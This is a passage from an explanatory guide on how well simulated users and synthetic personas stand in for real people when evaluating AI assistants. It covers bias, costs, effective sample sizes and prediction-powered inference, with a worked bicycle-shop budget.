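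At Amazon, Hut and Masoero simulated 67 past marketing tests with 1,000 agents per test, each based on a real customer from the original experiment. The agents reacted much more strongly than the customers had, whereas the Upworthy predictions were too weak. A correction based on one company's data could therefore make another's predictions worse.

The Amazon simulations predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of tests. Their classification of versions as worth launching, harmful or inconclusive matched the real results only 41% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and the margin of error is about 12 points, so the 41% may be no better than chance.

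Hut and Masoero then calibrated the simulator on customers' behaviour before each experiment. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error about 77-fold, making a typical error about nine times smaller. But most of the real effects were small, so shrinking every prediction towards zero would also have reduced the error considerably, without helping a company choose the better version. Spotify suggests using predictions to discard weak ideas before a real experiment or to make the experiment's results more precise, which still requires human data.

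### Distorted differences between groups

Companies also use personas to decide which customers to aim a product at, so the personas must accurately reproduce the differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers represented some dialect groups less accurately than others, and surveys of personas can fail in a similar way.

Banawa (2026), of the design research firm Nielsen Norman Group, asked 604 people and 120 synthetic respondents about professional terminology. Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that both groups mostly used terms containing "UX" (user experience), at about 70% for people and 84% for synthetic respondents. Among product managers, however, the figures were 44% for people and 93% for synthetic respondents.

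Pipeline Mag describes this as the simulation shrinking the differences between professions. For product managers, though, the simulation reversed the difference. Real product managers used UX terms less often than the average respondent, and synthetic ones used them more often.

Chen and colleagues found that simulated groups differed too much. They measured how strongly group membership predicts an answer with

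η² = variation between groups / total variation.

The share of variation in answers explained by group membership is 0% when the groups have the same average answer and 100% when everyone within a group gives the same answer. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers.

A simulator can raise η², making groups look more divided than they are, by exaggerating the gap between their averages or by making the members of each group too alike. For example, if two equally large groups give a product average ratings of 5 and 6 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group, η² is 0.25/(0.25 + 4) ≈ 6%. If the simulator gets both averages right but reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, η² rises to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 50%.

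Simulated respondents tend to be too alike. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared people's answers to ten attitude questions with those from two models. On every question, the models chose their most common answer more often than people chose theirs. On the question about interest in politics, the most common answer accounted for 35% of people's responses, 80% of Gemini's and 89% of GPT-5-mini's.

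Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly and found that the models exaggerated them two- to fourfold. A company using the models to find the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and most of the international ones.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because the human results came from the full surveys and the simulated ones from only about 100 respondents per question. Small groups differ by chance, which widens the gap between the highest and the lowest. Dividing 100 answers at random into seven groups gives an η² of about 6% on average. The typical excess in the American data was only 3 to 10 percentage points, so chance might explain much of it, but it cannot explain a value of 67%.

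The direction of the distortion may also depend on the personas. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026), one set of personas exaggerated the differences between countries, while two other sets appear to have understated them. A company therefore can't correct its results by assuming that the distortion always goes in the same direction.

A company can ask the same question of some real people in each group. With 50 people per group, the margin of error for a percentage is up to about 14 points. A sample of that size can reveal the 49-point error for product managers, but not a 10-point error, which could still lead the company to target the wrong customers.

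## Costs, sample sizes and combining simulated with human data

Even an imperfect simulator can be worth using if its conversations are cheap enough. How much a developer gains depends on the price of a human conversation, the size of the simulator's bias, and how closely simulated and human results agree from task to task.

### The price of 1,000 conversations

Suppose the bicycle shop tests its assistant in 1,000 conversations, each about a different request, with ten messages from the customer and ten replies. Developers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. Assume each customer message has 50 tokens and each reply has 250, while the shop's instructions to the assistant have 1,500 and the simulator's instructions have 500. The judge model reads the finished conversation and 1,000 tokens of criteria, then writes 500 tokens.

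The software sends the whole conversation again at every turn, so the assistant reads 1,550 tokens before its first reply and 4,250 before its tenth. Over *k* turns it reads

1,550*k* + 300*k*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens.

For ten turns, that is 29,000 tokens, although the conversation itself has only 3,000.

| Model | Tokens read per conversation | Tokens written per conversation | 1,000 conversations, mid-priced models | 1,000 conversations, top models |
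|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 29,000 | 2,500 | $83 | $332 |
| Simulator | 18,500 | 500 | $42 | $168 |
| Judge model | 4,000 | 500 | $13 | $52 |
| Total | 51,500 | 3,500 | $138 | $552 |

The mid-range prices are $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the rates Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in late 2026. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. The top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, each cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. With Claude Haiku 5.5 in all three roles, the total would be about $7.

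These totals depend heavily on the assumptions. Conversations of 20 turns would cost $389 at mid-range prices, nearly three times as much, because the models reread the earlier turns before each reply. If the tested model wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each reply, that would add $100.

Developers can save money by caching, which means storing text that the model has already processed. With GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI charges $2.50 per million tokens to store text for 30 minutes and 10 cents per million to reuse it. At those rates, caching could reduce the $138 to about $66. OpenAI also takes 40% off requests that can wait up to eight hours. The discount suits the judge model, but a conversation of 20 sequential messages could take almost a week.

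Human participants cost more than simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to need 35–40 minutes for four τ-bench conversations, or about ten minutes each. If participants earn $15 an hour and the recruitment platform adds a third, each conversation costs $3.33, plus about 10 cents for the tested model and the judge.

Simulated and human conversations also share some fixed costs. Assume a language model drafts the 1,000 tasks from old customer enquiries and an employee spends three minutes checking each one, which takes 50 hours. Work on the software takes another 20 hours, and checking the judge's verdicts takes 10. At $80 an hour, these 80 hours cost $6,400.

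Specialists are the most expensive option. If a doctor earns $150 an hour and needs 30 minutes to write a case with its scoring criteria, 1,000 cases cost $75,000. The tested model writes only one reply per case, as in HealthBench, and a doctor who spends ten minutes scoring it adds $25 per reply. The software again costs $1,600. If a judge model applies the criteria instead, doctors still check 100 of its verdicts, for $2,500.

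| Method | Fixed cost | Cost per conversation | First model tested | Each further model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | $6,400 | $0.14 | $6,538 | $138 |
| Paid participants | $6,400 | $3.43 | $9,829 | $3,429 |
| Specialists write and score | $76,600 | $25.01 | $101,611 | $25,011 |
| Specialists write, judge model scores | $79,100 | $0.02 | $79,124 | $24 |

A simulated conversation costs about a twenty-fifth as much as a human one, but the first complete simulated test costs two-thirds as much as a human one because most of the money goes into preparation. The savings come from reusing that preparation to test many versions. An expert-written test with a judge model is the cheapest to repeat, though its users cannot react to the tested model's replies.

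### What more conversations can and cannot fix

As in Hut and Masoero's account of simulated experiments, a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias, the gap between the simulator's success rate and people's. For *n* independent conversations,

expected squared error = bias² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

where *p* is the success rate with the kind of user in the sample. If the sample consists of people from the group the developer cares about, the bias is zero.

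In the τ-bench study with 451 people, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, a bias of up to 14.2 percentage points. The table shows the typical error, the square root of the expected squared error.

| Number of conversations | Typical error, simulated | Typical error, human |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.6 points | 13.9 points |
| 100 | 14.8 points | 4.8 points |
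| 1,000 | 14.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 100,000 | 14.2 points | 0.2 points |

The simulated error cannot fall below 14.2 points, however many conversations are simulated. A sample of *n* independent human conversations has a standard error of 14.2 points when 0.636 × 0.364/*n* = 0.142², which gives *n* = 11.5. Twelve such conversations, costing about $41, therefore estimate the success rate more accurately than any number of simulated ones. They are still a poor test, because their margin of error is about 27 points.

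This is the least favourable case, because 77.8% was the highest result among 31 simulators. Matching the accuracy of unlimited simulation would take 93 human conversations if the bias were 5 points, and 579 if it were 2 points. The $138 that buys 1,000 simulated conversations would buy 40 human ones, which estimate the success rate with a typical error of 7.6 points. Simulated conversations therefore give a better estimate for the same money if their bias is below about 7.5 points, but the shop cannot know whether it is without some human results.

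### Comparing two models

Bias can matter less when a developer only wants to know which of two models is better. If the simulator adds *b*₁ to the first model's success rate and *b*₂ to the second's, the error in the difference is *b*₁ − *b*₂. Suppose people succeed 60% of the time with the first model and 50% with the second. A simulator that adds 14 points to both gives 74% and 64%, so the ten-point lead is still correct.

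Developers often compare versions that differ only slightly, so large simulated samples are useful. To measure a difference to within 2 points, the shop needs about 4,400 independent conversations per version. These cost roughly $600 per version if simulated and $15,000 with humans. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed, since a difficult task tends to lower both scores. If the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, half as many conversations are enough.

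The biases are most likely to cancel when the two versions behave alike. They did not cancel for the bicycle shop's assistants A and B, because A asked about the helmet's condition and B usually didn't. The natural-sounding simulator mentioned the broken buckle without being asked, which raised A's success rate by 9 points and B's by 40, so it ranked B above A.

Success rates close to 100% also prevent a simulator's biases from cancelling out when two versions are compared. Suppose people succeed 80% of the time with one version and 95% with the other, and the simulator overstates the first rate by 14 points. It can overstate the second by at most 5, so the simulated gap is at most 6 points, compared with a real gap of 15.

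The user drift that Lin and colleagues described can also keep the biases from cancelling, because the two versions are then tested on different kinds of customers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* provides a little evidence on how stable simulators are across agents. It repeated the τ-bench tasks with five of the simulators and a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the simulators' ranking on the User-Sim Index stayed largely the same. Their habits seem to carry over from one agent to another, but nobody tested the second agent with people, so it is unknown whether the simulators distort both agents' success rates equally.

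### Repeated runs count for less

The formula for the expected squared error assumes independent conversations. Sixty attempts at the same task are not independent evidence about an assistant's performance on customers' requests in general, because they all share whatever makes that task easy or hard. Survey statisticians adjust for this with

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*v*),

where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *v* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If every task always succeeds or always fails, *v* is 1 and repetition adds nothing. If all tasks are equally difficult, *v* is 0 and every attempt counts in full.

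GPT-4o's original τ-bench results give a rough idea of *v*. It solved 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% in all eight attempts, which implies a *v* of about 0.4 if the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions. Now take the test from the beginning of this subject, with 50 goals, 20 personas and three attempts at each combination. Each goal appears 60 times, so the 3,000 conversations are worth

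3,000 / (1 + 59 × 0.4) = 122

independent ones. Even with unlimited attempts, the number could not exceed 50/0.4 = 125. Doubling the number of goals would do far more than doubling the number of attempts.

The same applies to personas. If the impatient commuter appears in 150 conversations, any mistake in how the simulator plays him is repeated 150 times. Repetition also reduces the effective size of human samples. The 495 human conversations in the τ-bench study cover 165 tasks three times each, so with the same *v* they provide about as much information as 275 independent ones.

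Repetition still helps measure how reliably an assistant handles the same request. A developer who cares only about a particular set of 50 tasks doesn't need this adjustment, because they aren't generalising to other tasks.

### How many respondents is a model worth?

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) expresses a simulator's accuracy as a number of people. It compares a language model to a call centre with a hidden staff of κ people, drawn at random from the population. Each query reaches one of them, so a researcher who makes enough queries learns the staff's average opinion precisely but never reaches anyone else. A model with a κ of 50 therefore gives as much information about the population as 50 human respondents, however many answers it generates.

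To estimate κ, the researchers use survey questions that people have already answered. For each question, they take the model's first *k* answers and calculate the interval

simulated average ± *z* × *s* × √(*C*/*k*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the simulated answers, *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and *C* is a factor that widens the interval. With a small *k* the interval is wide and usually contains the human average. As *k* grows, it closes in on the simulated average and starts to miss the human one. The method picks the largest *k* before the misses become too frequent. It allows misses on only 2.5% of questions for a 95% interval, because the human averages are themselves estimates. The estimate of κ is then *k*/*C*.

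Huang and colleagues applied a version of this method to eight models. On 385 opinion questions from American surveys, GPT-4o had the highest κ, about 58. On 412 school maths questions, where the models had to predict how many pupils would answer correctly, κ was around 20 pupils or fewer for every model. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

Even these numbers are probably too high, because the experiments used a more cautious interval than the formula above, and a wider interval allows a larger *k* before the misses begin. For GPT-4o, *k* was about 116 (58 × 2, since *C* was 2). At that *k*, the researchers' formula gives an interval that extends at least 0.36 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary survey needs at most about 30 people for a margin that wide, and fewer if opinions aren't evenly split between the extremes.

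The method is still a useful safeguard, because researchers can use it to decide when to stop generating answers. It would keep a company from making the mistake of reporting GPT-4o's average from a million personas with a tiny margin of error. It requires human answers to past questions similar to the new one. It measures the accuracy of an average, unlike the finding that 12.8 simulated players matched one recruited person.

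### Correcting many simulated results with a few human ones

If a simulator's bias is fairly consistent, a developer can measure it on a small human sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a general method for this, *prediction-powered inference*, in 2023. They designed it for any cheap prediction of an expensive measurement. Here, the prediction is a task's result with a simulated user, and the measurement is its result with a person.

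Let *N* be the number of tasks that only simulated users attempt, and *n* the number that both simulated users and people attempt. The estimate of the human success rate is

θ = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ᵢ + (1/*n*) Σ (*H*ⱼ − *S*ⱼ),

where *S* is the simulated result of a task and *H* the human result. The first term is the simulated success rate on the *N* tasks, and the second is the average correction from the *n* pairs. Suppose simulated customers succeed on 77% of 1,000 tasks. On another 100 tasks, they succeed 79% of the time and people 65%. The correction is −14 points, and the estimate is 63%.

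A large bias does not make a simulator hard to correct. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate for yes-or-no results. The part that comes from the *n* pairs is

(share of tasks on which *H* and *S* differ − bias²) / *n*.

Two simulators might each differ from people on 20% of tasks. If the first differs only by succeeding where people fail, its bias is 20 points and the formula gives 0.16/*n*. If the second errs equally often in both directions, it has no bias, but the formula gives 0.20/*n*. The first would be much more misleading on its own but takes fewer human conversations to correct.

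An erratic simulator can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human results alone. A later version of the method, known as PPI++, avoids this by adding a weight λ:

θ = human average on the pairs + λ × (simulated average on the *N* tasks − simulated average on the pairs).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimate, and λ = 0 leaves out the simulated results. In the example, the simulated customers did slightly better on the paired tasks than on the others (79% against 77%), which suggests that the people got slightly easier tasks. With λ = 0.7, the estimate is 65 + 0.7 × (77 − 79) = 63.6%.

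The best λ follows from the variance. Let σ_H and σ_S be the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, and *r* their correlation across tasks. If simulated results are so plentiful that chance in the *N* tasks no longer matters, the variance is

(σ_H² − 2λ*r*σ_Hσ_S + λ²σ_S²) / *n*.

This variance is smallest when λ = *r*σ_H/σ_S, where it equals (1 − *r*²)σ_H²/*n*. Human results alone have a variance of σ_H²/*n*, so adding the simulator means that 1 − *r*² times as many human conversations are needed for the same precision. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number needed, since 1 − 0.49 = 0.51.

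| Correlation between human and simulated results | Human conversations needed with λ = 1 | Human conversations needed with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 200 | 200 |
| 0.23 | 308 | 189 |
| 0.43 | 228 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 |

(The middle column assumes that human and simulated results vary equally.)

A correlation of 0.7 between human and simulated results is hard to reach. At the success rates from τ-bench, people would succeed on 636 of 1,000 tasks and simulated customers on 778. If the simulated customers succeed on every task where people do, the correlation is 0.71, the highest possible for single yes-or-no results at those rates. If they fail on just 50 of those 636 tasks, and the totals stay the same, it drops to 0.46. Chance alone will cause some disagreements of this kind, since one person may succeed at a task and the next fail.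 Averaging several simulated runs per task reduces the chance variation on the simulator's side but not on the human side.

### Conditions for the correction

The correction assumes the paired tasks are a random sample of all tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends that the human subset cover every subject area and include both easy and hard tasks. A shop that follows this advice by picking equal numbers of easy and hard tasks must weight the results by each group's share of the full set.

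The method also requires that human results not go missing for reasons related to the outcome. Suppose 100 people each attempt a task and 64 succeed, but half of the other 36 give up and close the page, so their conversations aren't recorded. The success rate among the 82 recorded conversations is 78%. The method would then adjust the simulated results towards 78% instead of 64%, and the margin of error would not account for this bias.

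The developer also needs enough pairs to estimate both the correction and λ. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which the method sometimes did worse than human data alone when there were very few human labels. The software it presents therefore requires at least 15 pairs to run the calculation. In about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference to find, its corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate, while ordinary tests on uncorrected judge scores did not. The shop would need far more than 15 pairs for a useful margin of error.

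The developer should also keep the simulator the same for both samples and not use the paired conversations to improve it. Otherwise the simulator will look more accurate on the pairs than on the other tasks.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, tackled the problem of unrepresentative human samples. They studied judge models that rate a conversation as a person with a particular background would, such as an older woman judging whether a reply is harmful. Their method keeps the structure of prediction-powered inference but adds two models. One, μ, predicts a human rating from the persona's rating, the rater's background and the content. The other, α, calculates how much weight each human rating should get, so that groups and topics missing from the sample count for more:

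θ = average of μ over the target group + average of α × (human rating − μ) over the human sample.

The method is called doubly robust because it remains valid if either model is accurate enough, even if the other is fairly poor. The researchers tested it by creating mismatches between the human sample and the target group. A 95% interval should contain the true average in 95% of tests.

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM conversations, ratings by GPT-5 | DICES conversations, ratings by people |
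|---|---|---|---|
| Human sample alone | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The near-zero results for PPI++ come from mismatches that the researchers built in, and would not occur with a well-drawn sample. But some mismatch is normal. In the original DICES data, 15% of raters were excluded for failing attention checks. On the DICES data, the doubly robust intervals were three times as wide as those of PPI++ but still somewhat too narrow, with 86% coverage.

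In the same experiment, the correlation between real models' persona ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5. With a representative sample, using judges with these correlations would reduce the number of human ratings needed by only 5% to 18%, as the earlier table shows.

Guerdan and colleagues corrected ratings of existing conversations. Correcting simulated users is harder because they also change the conversation itself. The method also works only if people with the same recorded traits give the same ratings, on average, in the sample and in the target group. In the bicycle shop example, a paid participant pretending to have a broken helmet must behave like a customer of the same age and background who really has one. If participants are more patient, every method described here will accurately estimate the success rate with participants but not with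 customers.

### A worked budget

Suppose the shop has paid the fixed costs and has $1,000 left to estimate how often its assistant succeeds. It uses mid-priced models, so a simulated conversation costs $0.14 and a human one $3.43. If simulated customers attempt *M* different tasks and people attempt *n* of them, the margin of error with the best λ is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/*M*]).

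For a success rate of 63.6%, this gives the following results.

| Plan | Simulated conversations | Human conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0 | 291 | 5.5 points |
| Both, correlation 0.3 | 1,000 | 251 | 5.7 points |
| Both, correlation 0.5 | 1,000 | 251 | 5.4 points |
| Both, correlation 0.7 | 1,000 | 251 | 4.7 points |

If the shop spent everything on simulation, it could run about 7,200 conversations, but the result could still be 14 points too high. In the mixed plans, $138 goes to simulation and the rest to people. With a correlation of 0.7, this is close to the best possible split, and testing with people alone would cost about $1,360 for the same precision. At 0.5 the gain is negligible, and at 0.3 the shop would do better to spend all the money on people.

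The price of simulation matters as much as its quality. If *q* is the square root of the simulated price divided by the human price, a mixed plan can beat people alone only when

*r* > 2*q* / (1 + *q*²).

The correlation has to exceed 0.39 for the mid-priced models and 0.67 for the top models, where a simulated conversation costs 55 cents. Halving the number of human conversations therefore saves much less than half the money. A shop that doesn't know the correlation can run 50 pairs first, for about $180. These pairs give a rough estimate and count towards the final sample.

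Simulation helps more when the shop has several versions to choose from. Suppose it has $3,000 and five versions of the assistant. If people tested all five, each version would get 174 conversations and a margin of error of 7.1 points. The shop could instead use simulated customers to rule out some of the versions.

| Step | Conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers try all five versions on 1,000 tasks | 5,000 | $690 |
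| People try each of the two leading versions | 572 | $1,962 |
| People try one of the other three, chosen at random | 100 | $343 |
| Total | 5,672 | $2,995 |

Each leading version now gets 286 human conversations. Its margin of error is 5.6 points even if the shop leaves the simulated results out of the final estimate, and 5.1 points if it includes them and the correlation is 0.5. Most of the improvement comes from not using human conversations to test weak versions.

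The simulator may have eliminated the best version, for example if that version's strength is asking questions that simulated customers make unnecessary. The 100 conversations with a rejected version help check for this. Their margin of error is about 9 points, so they would reveal a mistake as large as the one with assistants A and B, but only if the shop happened to pick the right rejected version. If the rejected version does as well with people as the two leaders, the shop should test the remaining two versions with people before choosing.
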